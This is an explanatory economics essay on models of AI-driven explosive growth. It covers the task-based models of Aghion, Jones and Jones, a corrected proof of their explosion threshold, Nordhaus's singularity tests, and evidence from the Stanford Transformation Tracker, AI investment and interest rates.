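Proving theorems is another part of producing ideas, and economic theory has a small example. A proof in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues contains a false step. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. A note in Jones's annotated copy now also links to an "elegant" proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, so AI could do the proving, although it took a person to notice the error.

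If machines took over half of the remaining research tasks within ten years, or about 7% of those left each year, ideas would be growing about 3.6 times as fast by the end of the decade. This assumes that σ is 0.5, the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and research machines are plentiful. For the economy as a whole, with φ at −2, growth would rise from 0.33% to 1.2%. In a field like computer chips, with φ at 0.8, it would rise from 5% to 18%.

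AI research may be more like chips than like the whole economy, since much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers. Crop scientists still have to wait for the harvest, and clinical researchers have to follow patients for months or years. As long as such steps are essential and slow, rapid automation of AI research would be weak evidence of equally rapid automation elsewhere.

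## When the models produce explosive growth

In the examples so far, people kept some of the research tasks, and growth settled at a steady rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones also asked what happens when machines do every task, or enough of them for growth to keep accelerating. They worked through four examples and classified the outcomes as the Type I or Type II explosions introduced earlier.

In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and doubles every 40 years, it reaches 64% after 200 years. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens if the growth rate doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10 and so on, because infinitely many doublings then fit into 80 years.

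People who predict a "singularity" can mean either type of explosion. Aghion and colleagues interpret the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as a Type II explosion, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045 as Type I.

Trammell thinks it misses the point to object that infinite output is physically impossible, since growing at 2% a year forever is presumably impossible too. The two types are a guide to when AI should speed up growth and roughly how much. They describe output in a model, which may differ from official statistics. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that technology could advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in measured GDP growth.

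### When machines make all the goods

If machines do every task in producing goods, output is Y = A·K, as in the AK model, and growth is

g_Y = g + s·A − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. Take the earlier economy, with A = 1/3, a saving rate of 21% and wear of 5%, and let A grow by 2% a year. Output grows by 4% a year at first, 11% after 35 years and 25% after 70. This is a Type I explosion, which Nordhaus's model also produces when σ is above 1.

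Trammell points out that A only has to rise without limit, even if its growth rate isn't constant, which it does in Jones's model even with a constant number of researchers. The explosion can then be extremely slow. If φ is −2 and A grows by 1% in the first year, A takes 233 years to double and almost 1,900 more to double again. Over the first 233 years, output growth rises only from 3% to about 9% a year.

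A fall in saving probably would not prevent the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek show that, if A keeps growing at a constant rate and people have standard preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from speeding up.

### When machines do all the research

In the next example, people make goods (Y = A·L) and machines do all the research:

new ideas per year = K·A^φ

People build the machines out of output, which rises with A, so K rises with A too. Aghion and colleagues first simplify the problem by putting A in place of K, which gives

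new ideas per year = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of ideas is then A^φ. If φ is above 0, the growth rate rises as ideas accumulate. To find the path, rearrange the equation as A^−(1+φ) dA = dt and integrate from the starting stock A₀:

A₀^−φ − A^−φ = φ·t

A = [1/(A₀^−φ − φ·t)]^(1/φ)

The stock of ideas becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at the date

t* = 1/(φ·A₀^φ)

Since A₀^φ is the starting growth rate, the date is 1/(φ × starting growth rate) years away. If φ = 0.5 and ideas grow by 2% a year at first, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

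| Year | Stock of ideas (start = 1) | Growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% |

Steady growth of 2% a year would have multiplied the stock of ideas by only about seven in 99 years. The two paths are close only in the early decades. After 25 years, the stock is 1.8 times its starting level on the explosive path and 1.6 times on the steady one.

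Machines take time to accumulate, so the simplification makes the explosion come too soon. When capital has its own equation, the explosion takes about twice as long to arrive, but Aghion and colleagues show that it still happens whenever φ is above 0.

With a constant number of human researchers, a Type II explosion requires φ above 1. If machines do the research, φ only needs to be above 0, because new ideas raise output and the extra output pays for more research machines. Computer chips, at about 0.8, meet the lower requirement, but the American economy as a whole, at about −2, does not.

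At −2, automating only research has a small effect in the long run. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, it raises growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year. It could still cause a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. Their calculation uses an estimate of the brain's computing power at least ten times lower than Restrepo's. The computing power of Nvidia's chips had been doubling every ten months. Some of the extra research could also go into automating the rest of the economy, which matters more for long-run growth.

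### When machines do only some of the tasks

Growth can explode even if people keep part of the work in both goods production and research, provided that σ between tasks is 1. The equations are then

Y = A^η·K^α·L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^b·A^φ

apart from a constant for the fixed number of researchers. Machines do a share α of the tasks in goods production and a share b of the tasks in research. The exponent η is the weight of ideas in output: 1% more ideas raise output by η%. If A is measured as TFP, η is 1.

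Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation of the condition for an explosion. If capital keeps pace with output, K is proportional to A^η·K^α, and therefore to A^(η/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

A^(ηb/(1−α) − (1−φ))

If the exponent is positive, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate, just as it did with φ above 0 in the previous example. The exponent is positive when

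ηb/((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

The left-hand side measures how strongly ideas and capital reinforce each other. If η = 1, φ = −2, and machines do all the research (b = 1) but only 40% of goods production (α = 0.4), it equals 1/(0.6 × 3) = 0.56. A 1% increase in ideas eventually raises capital by 1.67%, which supports a further 0.56% increase in ideas. The next round adds 0.31%, and the effect dies out.

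If machines instead do 80% of goods production and 70% of research, the ratio is 0.7/(0.2 × 3) = 1.17. A 1% increase in ideas raises capital by 5%, which supports another 1.17% increase in ideas, and each round is larger than the last. Growth explodes even though people still do 30% of the research, whereas it did not explode in the economy where they did none.

Even an economy below the threshold grows faster than it would if people did all the research. If its population grows by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.25% a year in the long run, instead of 0.56%.

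The threshold depends heavily on φ. If machines do the same share of tasks in goods production and research, and η is 1, the share needed for an explosion is:

| φ | Share of tasks machines must do |
|---|---|
| −2 (the American economy) | more than 75% |
| 0 | more than 50% |
| 0.8 (computer chips) | more than 17% |

An economy just past the threshold may still take centuries to explode. The next table uses exact solutions of the equations for economies that start with output growth of 5% a year, with φ = −2 and no depreciation.

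| Goods tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | Growth passes 30% a year after | Output becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 683 years | 820 years |
| 90% | 90% | 128 years | 153 years |
| 100% | 100% | 83 years | 100 years |

World Commerce Review's 2026 column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* used a model of this kind and found that automating only 13% of tasks would be enough to produce explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. According to the column, these low figures depend on setting σ to 1, which rules out weak links.

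With σ below 1, growth can explode only if machines do every task in goods production or every task in research. If σ is instead 0.5 in the economy where machines do 80% of goods tasks and 70% of research tasks, workers can produce at most 25 times what they could without machines, and researchers can find ideas at most 11 times as fast, however many machines the economy builds. Once it has used up these gains, ideas go back to growing by 0.33% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1%.

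The limits are much less restrictive when few tasks remain to be automated. At 99% automation, with the ceiling of 10,000 calculated earlier, growth could be very fast for decades before the last 1% of tasks slowed it. The realistic value of σ therefore matters more than the exact threshold, and Jones and Tonetti put σ well below 1.

### The error in the published proof

The derivation above assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which is not quite true while growth accelerates, so the threshold needs a proof. The proof in Aghion and colleagues' chapter multiplies the growth rates of ideas and capital, replaces each K with A and adds up the exponents. The chapter gives the sum as the threshold ratio minus 1, which is positive whenever the ratio is above 1, but the correct sum is η + α + b + φ − 3. In the economy with 80% and 70% of tasks automated, the correct sum is −2.5 rather than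 the 0.17 the proof requires, so the proof fails.

Trammell corrected this false step, one of at least ten errors in the chapter, counting typos. The threshold itself was right, and none of the errors overturned the chapter's main conclusions, but Trammell complained that they make it harder for readers to trust results they have not checked.

Trammell's proof was not simple, and Jones suspected there was a neater one. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) says he had long wanted to test AI models on the problem. On 13 December 2025, he gave it to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

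ChatGPT's proof replaces capital and ideas with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Without depreciation, the change in k is proportional to a^(η/(1−φ)), and the change in a is proportional to k^(b/(1−α)). The product of the two exponents is the threshold ratio.

Combining the equations shows that the rate at which *a* increases is eventually at least proportional to a power of *a*. This power is above 1 if and only if the threshold ratio is above 1, and a power above 1 makes *a* infinite at a finite date. For the economy with 80% and 70% of tasks automated, the power is only about 1.04, which is why its explosion takes so long. Depreciation does not change the threshold, because it rises only in proportion to capital and the feedback between capital and ideas eventually outgrows it.

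### Self-improving intelligence and physical work

Many futurists expect the explosion to start with an AI system that improves itself. To model this, Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into cognitive and physical ones and let productivity in cognitive tasks follow

new cognitive productivity per year = A_cog^(1+ω)

This equation has the same form as the one for automated research, with ω in place of φ. If ω is above 0, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

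Infinite intelligence does not necessarily produce infinite output. Suppose half of all tasks are physical and done by people, and σ is 0.5. Even if cognitive work becomes free and every worker moves to physical tasks, output only quadruples. Output explodes only if the superintelligence also keeps raising productivity in physical work.

In Aghion and colleagues' equation for physical productivity, progress equals cognitive productivity, raised to some positive power, multiplied by a combination of capital and labour. An explosion in intelligence therefore causes an explosion in physical productivity. But because the two terms are multiplied, better thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, so a single laboratory with unlimited intelligence would make unlimited progress. If research also needs slow experiments that thinking cannot replace, physical productivity does not explode.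 Aghion and colleagues also mention the possibility of a fixed physical limit on productivity.

### The result that the chapter left unstated

The threshold formula implies that if machines do all of goods production and all of research, a Type II explosion follows, however quickly ideas become harder to find. As machines take over the last goods tasks, 1 − α approaches zero, so the ratio rises without limit whatever the value of φ. This implication is more radical than any of the four examples. Trammell wrote that it "could have been the paper's headline result", but that the chapter doesn't quite state it.

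This is because machines can then build more machines without any new ideas. The number of research machines grows at least exponentially, which is enough to keep ideas growing whatever the value of φ, as long as it is constant. The new ideas then make the machines multiply faster. A lower φ only delays the explosion. With output growth starting at 5% a year, output becomes infinite after 100 years if φ is −2 and after 260 years if φ is −10. The machines must initially produce more than enough to replace those that wear out.

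Trammell thought the chapter as a whole played down the possibility of radical change, because it followed its examples of explosive growth with reasons they might fail. He suspected its authors worried that other economists, tired of false alarms about machines replacing workers, would react badly. But the economist Patrick Francois, whose comment follows the chapter, readily accepted that machines might soon make most human work redundant and went on to discuss the politics.

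Aghion and colleagues generally agreed with both reviewers and replied to Trammell in detail about the errors and the research agenda. Charles Jones has since put more weight on the possibility of faster growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it.

Trammell's complaint is justified because the omission affects one of the chapter's arguments. The chapter lists the growing difficulty of finding ideas as something that could prevent an explosion even with complete automation. In its model, this is true if machines do all the research and people still make the goods, but not if machines do both.

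### What could stop an explosion

If machines can never do some essential tasks and σ is below 1, growth will not explode, though it could still be faster than it is today.

Growth also depends on which tasks still need people. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires people. Capital then grows rapidly by itself. If σ is 1 in the production of consumer goods and capital has a weight of one third, capital growth of 15% a year raises consumption by 5% a year, and labour keeps two thirds of the income from making those goods. If σ is below 1, the supply of labour still limits consumption.

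Trammell and Korinek doubt that many tasks will remain unautomated forever. People have a finite set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do any new job that people can do. Even expensive machines could eventually replace workers. If a machine costs 100 times as much as the worker it could replace, and wages grow by 2% a year, it becomes worth buying after about 230 years even if its price never falls. That is a long time, though, and some customers will still want a person to do the work.

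A shortage of new ideas is a weaker obstacle once machines make all the goods, since no constant φ can then prevent an explosion. Only a finite supply of ideas or a limit on the speed of research could do so. If ideas run out when A is ten times its starting level of 1/3, the growth rate stops rising once it reaches 65% a year. If research experiments instead have to be done one after another, adding machines cannot raise the growth rate of ideas above some maximum. That prevents a Type II explosion, but steady growth in ideas still produces a Type I explosion.

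The equations also leave out the time it takes to build things. They assume that a new idea immediately raises output, and that the extra output immediately funds more research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that output cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round of this loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least a year, for example, at most 50 rounds fit into 50 years, and output is still finite at the end. This is a good reason to doubt that a real economy could follow a Type II path for long, although growth could still accelerate a great deal.

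Physical limits could hold back growth even if machines did every task and ideas never ran out. Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. The fastest computer of 2016 performed about 10^11 times as many operations per second as the fastest one in 1943, but power plants became only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. If energy is essential to production, it can become the bottleneck, and then even infinitely fast computers would add little to output.

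Trammell and Korinek think that natural resources are unlikely to limit growth soon. Resources account for less than 5% of income, and the share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If energy use rose in line with output, it would reach that amount in about 430 years at 2% annual growth and about 32 years at 30%. Energy limits could therefore end explosive growth within decades, but only after output had grown thousands of times over.

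How much resources slow growth before then depends on how easily machines can replace them. If σ between resources and other inputs is 1, resources have a weight of 5%, and machines do all the other work in production, then growth still explodes at φ = −2 once machines do more than 15% of research. If σ is below 1, resources take a growing share of income as machines become abundant, and they eventually stop the acceleration. But if machines also do all the research, the acceleration continues until that share reaches about a third.

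Companies might also lose their reason to invent if rivals replace each new product sooner, as with the drug in the earlier example. In the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' chapter, every innovation has two stages. First a new general technology arrives, which can happen faster with AI, and then human researchers develop a product that uses it. In this model, if the first stage becomes instantaneous, people stop doing research and growth falls to zero.

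That conclusion does not seem to follow from the appendix's equations. Suppose the first stage takes ten years and the second five, so a product earns profits for 15 years. If AI makes the first stage instantaneous, the product earns profits for only five years, and some researchers leave. But with fewer researchers, the second stage takes longer and each product earns profits for longer, which makes research more attractive again. The number of researchers settles below its original level but above zero, and growth can be higher than before because nobody has to wait for the first stage.

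The appendix adds two qualifications. Growth can explode again if machines can also do the second stage. If speeding up the first stage costs money, companies will stop paying for it once it no longer leads to profitable products. Trammell adds that copying or replacing other people's inventions could have its own bottlenecks.

Disappearing profits can restrain growth in other models even when research requires no human labor. Trammell and Korinek point out that in many models of creative destruction, capital is the only input to research, yet growth does not explode. Companies invest only if they expect an invention to stay ahead of its rivals long enough to pay for itself, which limits how quickly inventions can follow one another. This limit applies to research that companies fund for profit. Governments already fund a good deal of research without expecting a profit, and they could fund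 automated research the same way.

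## Tests for an approaching economic singularity

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it well before growth reaches 20% a year, the rate Nordhaus uses to date a singularity. In his model of computers replacing labour, productivity growth picks up, capital's share of income rises, and computers and software make up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus tested these predictions on US data. He wanted a "running scoreboard" that would show whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating.

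### Three versions of the list

Five of the seven tests in the 2015 working paper were negative for an approaching singularity. One of those five looked at consumers, who had shifted their spending slightly away from goods with falling relative prices, and this slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. The other six tests looked at production, and Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that in four of them the data had the opposite sign from the model's prediction.

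The 2017 revision treats consumers separately and changes the list of tests for production. Nordhaus dropped two tests with negative results, on wages and on the price of capital goods, and added the elasticity of substitution (σ) and a check for errors in the productivity statistics. Wages should accelerate in his model, but real pay growth in American private business slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% from 2000 to 2013.

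| Test (2017) | Prediction | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–14, below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Near 40%, up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
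| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Hidden productivity growth | TFP accelerates outside information technology | No general acceleration | Negative |

The 2021 journal article proposes the same six indicators and again concludes that the singularity is not near. Some of its data are much older than the article. Nordhaus (2021) deposited the files as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. The capital stock file dates from June 2014, and the file comparing productivity series dates from September 2019. The tests therefore describe an economy in which AI still did very little.

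### Substitution between capital and labour

The results of Nordhaus's model depend on σ, and the studies he collected disagree about its value. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced the constant-σ production function in 1961, mostly found values below 1. Ernst Berndt found about 1.2 in 1976, and Robert Chirinko favoured values below 1 in a 2008 survey. Of two studies from 2014, one found about 1.25 and the other found 0.7 for American manufacturing. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues stress that the estimates depend heavily on researchers' methods and on publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others.

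Nordhaus's most important test is whether σ is above 1, and the result depends on an assumption about technology that can't be checked with his data. Capital per worker has risen for decades, and capital's share of income has risen since about 1980. If technology has favoured neither input, σ must be above 1, but if technology has steadily shifted income towards capital, σ could be below 1. For 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated σ at 1.08 on the first assumption and 0.66 on the second. For the years since 1965, he estimated 1.19 and 0.83.

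He also looked at how easily information capital replaces other capital, by comparing changes in its share of the capital stock with changes in its price. For information-processing equipment, σ was about 1.57 from 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 after 2000. For software, it was still 1.25 after 2000.

Even a precise estimate of how well past machines replaced people would be a poor guide to AI. In the task model, a low σ between tasks also doesn't rule out explosive growth if machines eventually do every task.

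### Productivity growth and what the statistics miss

Faster productivity growth is the most important prediction, but it would not prove much by itself because productivity can accelerate for many reasons. Measured by decade, American TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that the statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus answered that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so much of the missing progress should show up in the productivity of the industries that use it. If statisticians underrate the software an airline buys, for example, the airline will seem to carry more passengers with the same inputs, which will raise measured TFP growth in air transport. TFP growth there rose from 2.1% a year in 1987–2000 to 3.2% in 2000–14, but it slowed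 in many other industries, and Nordhaus found no general acceleration outside the computer industry.

Technology sold directly to consumers is harder to check because no later industry reveals the error. Nordhaus estimated these purchases at 2.5% of GDP and assumed, as an upper bound, that the statistics understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He gives the effect on total productivity growth as 0.025% a year. The correct product is ten times larger:

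2.5% × 10% = 0.25% a year

Nordhaus wrote that the error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. That is true of an error of 0.025 percentage points, but 0.25 points would be a quarter of the 1.0% measured TFP growth in 2000–14. His conclusion about the singularity still holds, because growth of 1.25% is far from explosive. However, the upper bound on the error would rise with spending, reaching one percentage point a year if consumers spent 10% of GDP on technology whose improvement the statistics missed to the same degree.

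### Capital's share and the year 2100

Nordhaus counts all income other than pay for labour as capital income. That includes depreciation, housing rents and some income that really comes from work, so he regards the measured rise as an upper bound.

In his simulation, growth crosses 20% a year when capital's share reaches 80%. To date this for the United States, he extended the recent trend. From about 40% in 2015, an increase of 0.47 points a year gives

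(80 − 40)/0.47 = 85 years

or the year 2100. He adds a margin of 20 years either way, depending on the sample period. That margin is too narrow. He also reports a trend of about 0.2 points a year for the period since 1990, and at that pace the share would need 200 years to reach 80%.

The model also doesn't imply that capital's share of income rises in a straight line. With σ at 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income grows a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. At a 40% share, a rise of 0.47 points a year implies that effective capital per worker is growing by about 10% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the share would take a little over 90 years to reach 80%, so a straight line is a fair approximation up to that level.

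But in the model, effective capital grows faster over time, because faster output growth allows more investment in machines. If the workforce is constant, effective capital must be growing by 25% a year when capital's share is 80% and output is growing by 20% a year. If effective capital's growth rate climbs steadily from 10% to 25%, the share reaches 80% after about 51 years, in the mid-2060s. A change in σ matters even more. If AI raised it from 1.25 to 2, the share would reach 80% in about 36 years, even if effective capital kept growing by 10% a year.

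These dates, which are not forecasts, show that a trend measured before the acceleration gives little information about when it will happen, especially if AI changes how easily machines replace people.

The test can also give false negatives and false positives. In the task models, growth can accelerate while capital's share stays constant, and growing market power can raise the measured share without any automation.

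### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected capital to grow ever faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio of private capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information-processing equipment rose relative to output, by 3.9% a year in the last period, but it was too small a share of capital to raise the overall ratio.

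His equations do not clearly predict a rise, however. With a constant workforce, the ratio of capital to output grows by

(1 − α)·g_K − α·h

a year, where α is capital's share, g_K is the growth rate of the number of machines and h is how fast they improve. Suppose machines improve by 10% a year.

| Capital's share | Change in the ratio if the number of machines grows by 5% a year | If it grows by 20% a year |
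|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0% | +10% |
| 1/2 | −2.5% | +5% |
| 80% | −7% | −4% |
| 100% | −10% | −10% |

Early on, the ratio may rise, stay flat or fall. Close to the singularity, it falls because each machine produces more every year. An economist waiting for the ratio to rise sharply might instead see it fall throughout the explosion in growth.

Nordhaus's prediction works better if a machine that is twice as good counts as two machines. In the earlier example with σ at 1.25, capital measured this way rises from 1 to 80 times output as capital's share rises from a third to 80%, then levels off at 243 times output. The official figures that Nordhaus used are corrected for quality, so they are closer to this measure. Their fall is some evidence that the United States was not on the model's path. Even with this measure, the ratio of capital to output should rise "ever faster" only if capital growth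 accelerates strongly. If effective capital grows by a constant 15% a year, the ratio's growth slows from 10% a year to 3%.

### Information capital

The first table shows the combined share of the capital stock made up of information-processing equipment and intellectual property, such as software and research. That share rose by only one percentage point between 1990 and 2012. Software's share more than doubled, from 0.7% to 1.6%, but computers' share fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, partly because computers had become so much cheaper.

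Nordhaus calculated that information capital would not reach 80% of the capital stock within a century; if the growth rate of 1960 to 2012 continued, it would take about 137 years. The 80% threshold is questionable, because in his simulation it refers to capital's share of income, and all capital is information capital from the start. The simulation gives no reason to think that growth takes off when computers and software make up 80% of a country's capital. Growth could presumably explode while most of the country's wealth was still in buildings and power plants.

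Readers drew different conclusions from the tests as a whole. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who posted the paper thought Nordhaus considered a singularity before 2100 unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 10% at most. One commenter accepted the slow productivity growth and the long extrapolations as evidence against an early singularity, but would lower the probability by 2100 only to "less than 50%". The commenter thought Nordhaus relied on a little short-term data and on strong assumptions about the form technological change would take.

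### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly version of the scoreboard, the Transformation Tracker, which keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of capital. The lab leaves out σ and unmeasured productivity because it can't get reliable and timely figures for them. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because the ratio might rise at first and then fall. The rise would come from companies building machines before automation has spread far enough to raise output.

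The lab added output growth, interest rates and energy use, along with a measure of how close machines are to reproducing themselves. This measure is the share of spending on electronics that eventually goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose that, of $100 spent on electronics, the manufacturer keeps $60, of which $30 goes to owners of capital, and pays $40 for parts, of which $20 goes to owners of capital further back in the supply chain. The share is then 50%. At 100%, machines would make electronics from start to finish without human labour, which is the condition for the fastest growth explosions in the models.

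For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates how the indicator might have wandered after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A current value above 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. A value in the bottom fifth counts as evidence against. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

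| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share across the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |

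The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would land in the top two categories by chance. Six did, and none of the twelve gave evidence against a transformation. But the indicators are not independent, since three of the six measure the weight of information technology in the capital stock.

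Because the lab compares current values with 2010 levels, an old trend that continues can count as "strong" evidence. This has happened with capital's share and with software and research, both of which were already rising before 2019. The method can detect a slow transformation that began long ago, but it doesn't separate the effect of recent AI from that of earlier trends.

The 2026 pattern is much like the one Nordhaus found. The shares of capital and information capital point towards a transformation, but productivity does not. In an earlier edition of the tracker, three indicators gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The change since then is in real interest rates, which have moved from neutral to mild evidence.

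### What AI investment implies

The lab deliberately tracks effects that have already happened. Companies and investors act on what they expect, so their behaviour might give an earlier signal. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expected $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP, and $1,090 billion in 2027. Telecommunications investment in the boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

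They ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to pay off. In their model, a company whose productivity doubles wants twice as much capital. A quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so annual spending of $155 billion would have maintained a stock of $620 billion before the boom. If the companies now want x times that stock, their spending from 2024 to 2027 has to cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years' wear on the new stock:

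155 + 620·(x − 1) + 3·155·x = 2,452

The right-hand side is the four-year total in billions of dollars, and the solution is x = 2.7. On this reasoning, managers believe AI has made their sector 2.7 times as productive.

The figure depends on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI, since Amazon was also building warehouses. If half of the total was unrelated to AI and stayed constant, the same calculation would give x = 4.4.

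A 2.7-fold increase alone adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% probability. In the best case, which they call "singularity", the extra growth totals 58 percentage points by 2030. This averages about 12% a year over four years, which is fast by historical standards but below Nordhaus's threshold. The investment data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the 25% probability of both further jumps is an assumption.

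Their estimate for the longer run comes from share prices. In May 2026 the dividends of large American companies were 1.06% of their share prices, so investors who want a return of about 8% must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. But companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share without any growth in the economy, so 7% probably overstates the economic growth investors expect.

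The greater difficulty is that spending reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the surplus fibre-optic cable of the late 1990s, and add that when companies each hope to win most of a market, together they can invest more than the technology justifies. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that overvaluation may even start an AI boom. High share prices finance machines, which remain useful after prices fall. In his model, heavy investment is compatible with both a bubble and a lasting increase in output.

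The effect on GDP so far is small by comparison. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP in the year to the end of 2025, according to a figure cited by Wachter and Wachter. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still saw no break in productivity growth. For now, the boom seems to be raising output mainly through companies' spending on equipment. Any investment boom would do this, whether or not the equipment later replaced labour.

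### What interest rates imply

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that uses government bonds. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill them have even less. In both cases borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. The three economists developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In its simplest form,

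real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ·g

where g is the expected growth rate of consumption and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and γ = 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote the post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

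But investors are not certain that explosive growth is coming, and the test is much weaker when they think it is merely possible. Suppose there is some chance that AI will make money worthless within 30 years, through either extinction or extreme abundance. A 30-year bond is then worth having only if this doesn't happen. If the bond would otherwise return 2% a year, a 10% chance raises its yearly return by only about 0.4 percentage points, and a 50% chance by about 2.4.

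The test also requires knowing what interest rates would be without AI, which nobody can observe. The real return on 30-year American government bonds was about 2.7% in the spring of 2026. If it would have been 2% without AI, the implied probability is about 19%. If it would have been 1%, the probability is about 39%, and if AI made no difference, it is zero. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe disagreement among Federal Reserve officials about the underlying level of real interest rates, including how AI and recent tariffs have affected it.

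The response to news about AI should be easier to isolate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

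This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for good news about AI. With γ = 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If the effects of all 30 releases had lasted, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Alternatively, each release may have reduced the perceived probability of extinction or extreme abundance, but it seems odd that faster progress would lower their combined probability.

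Other models can explain the falls without lower growth. In Caballero's, AI moves income towards owners of capital, who save more, and the extra saving pushes interest rates down. In Caleb Maresca's model, the abstract of which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. An earlier paper by Maresca (2025) found the opposite, that merely expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

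Wachter and Wachter's results fall in between, with safe interest rates rising by only about half a percentage point despite much faster expected growth, because the uncertainty makes people want safe savings. The interest-rate test therefore has the same weakness as the ratio of capital to output, since economists disagree about whether the measure should rise or fall. Very high real interest rates would still be a striking sign that investors expect rapid growth, but moderate rates can't rule it out.

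### How much warning the data would give

All the tests that use realised output and productivity could miss an approaching singularity. If the remaining human tasks hold back production, the statistics may look ordinary until machines do nearly everything. Nordhaus's example of aircraft pilots has the same logic, since the limit remains until no pilots are needed.

The task model can put numbers on this. Suppose machines are plentiful and take over one percentage point of all tasks each year, with displaced workers moving to the tasks that are left. Growth is then:

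| Tasks people still do | Growth if σ between tasks is 0.5 | If σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% | 20% |

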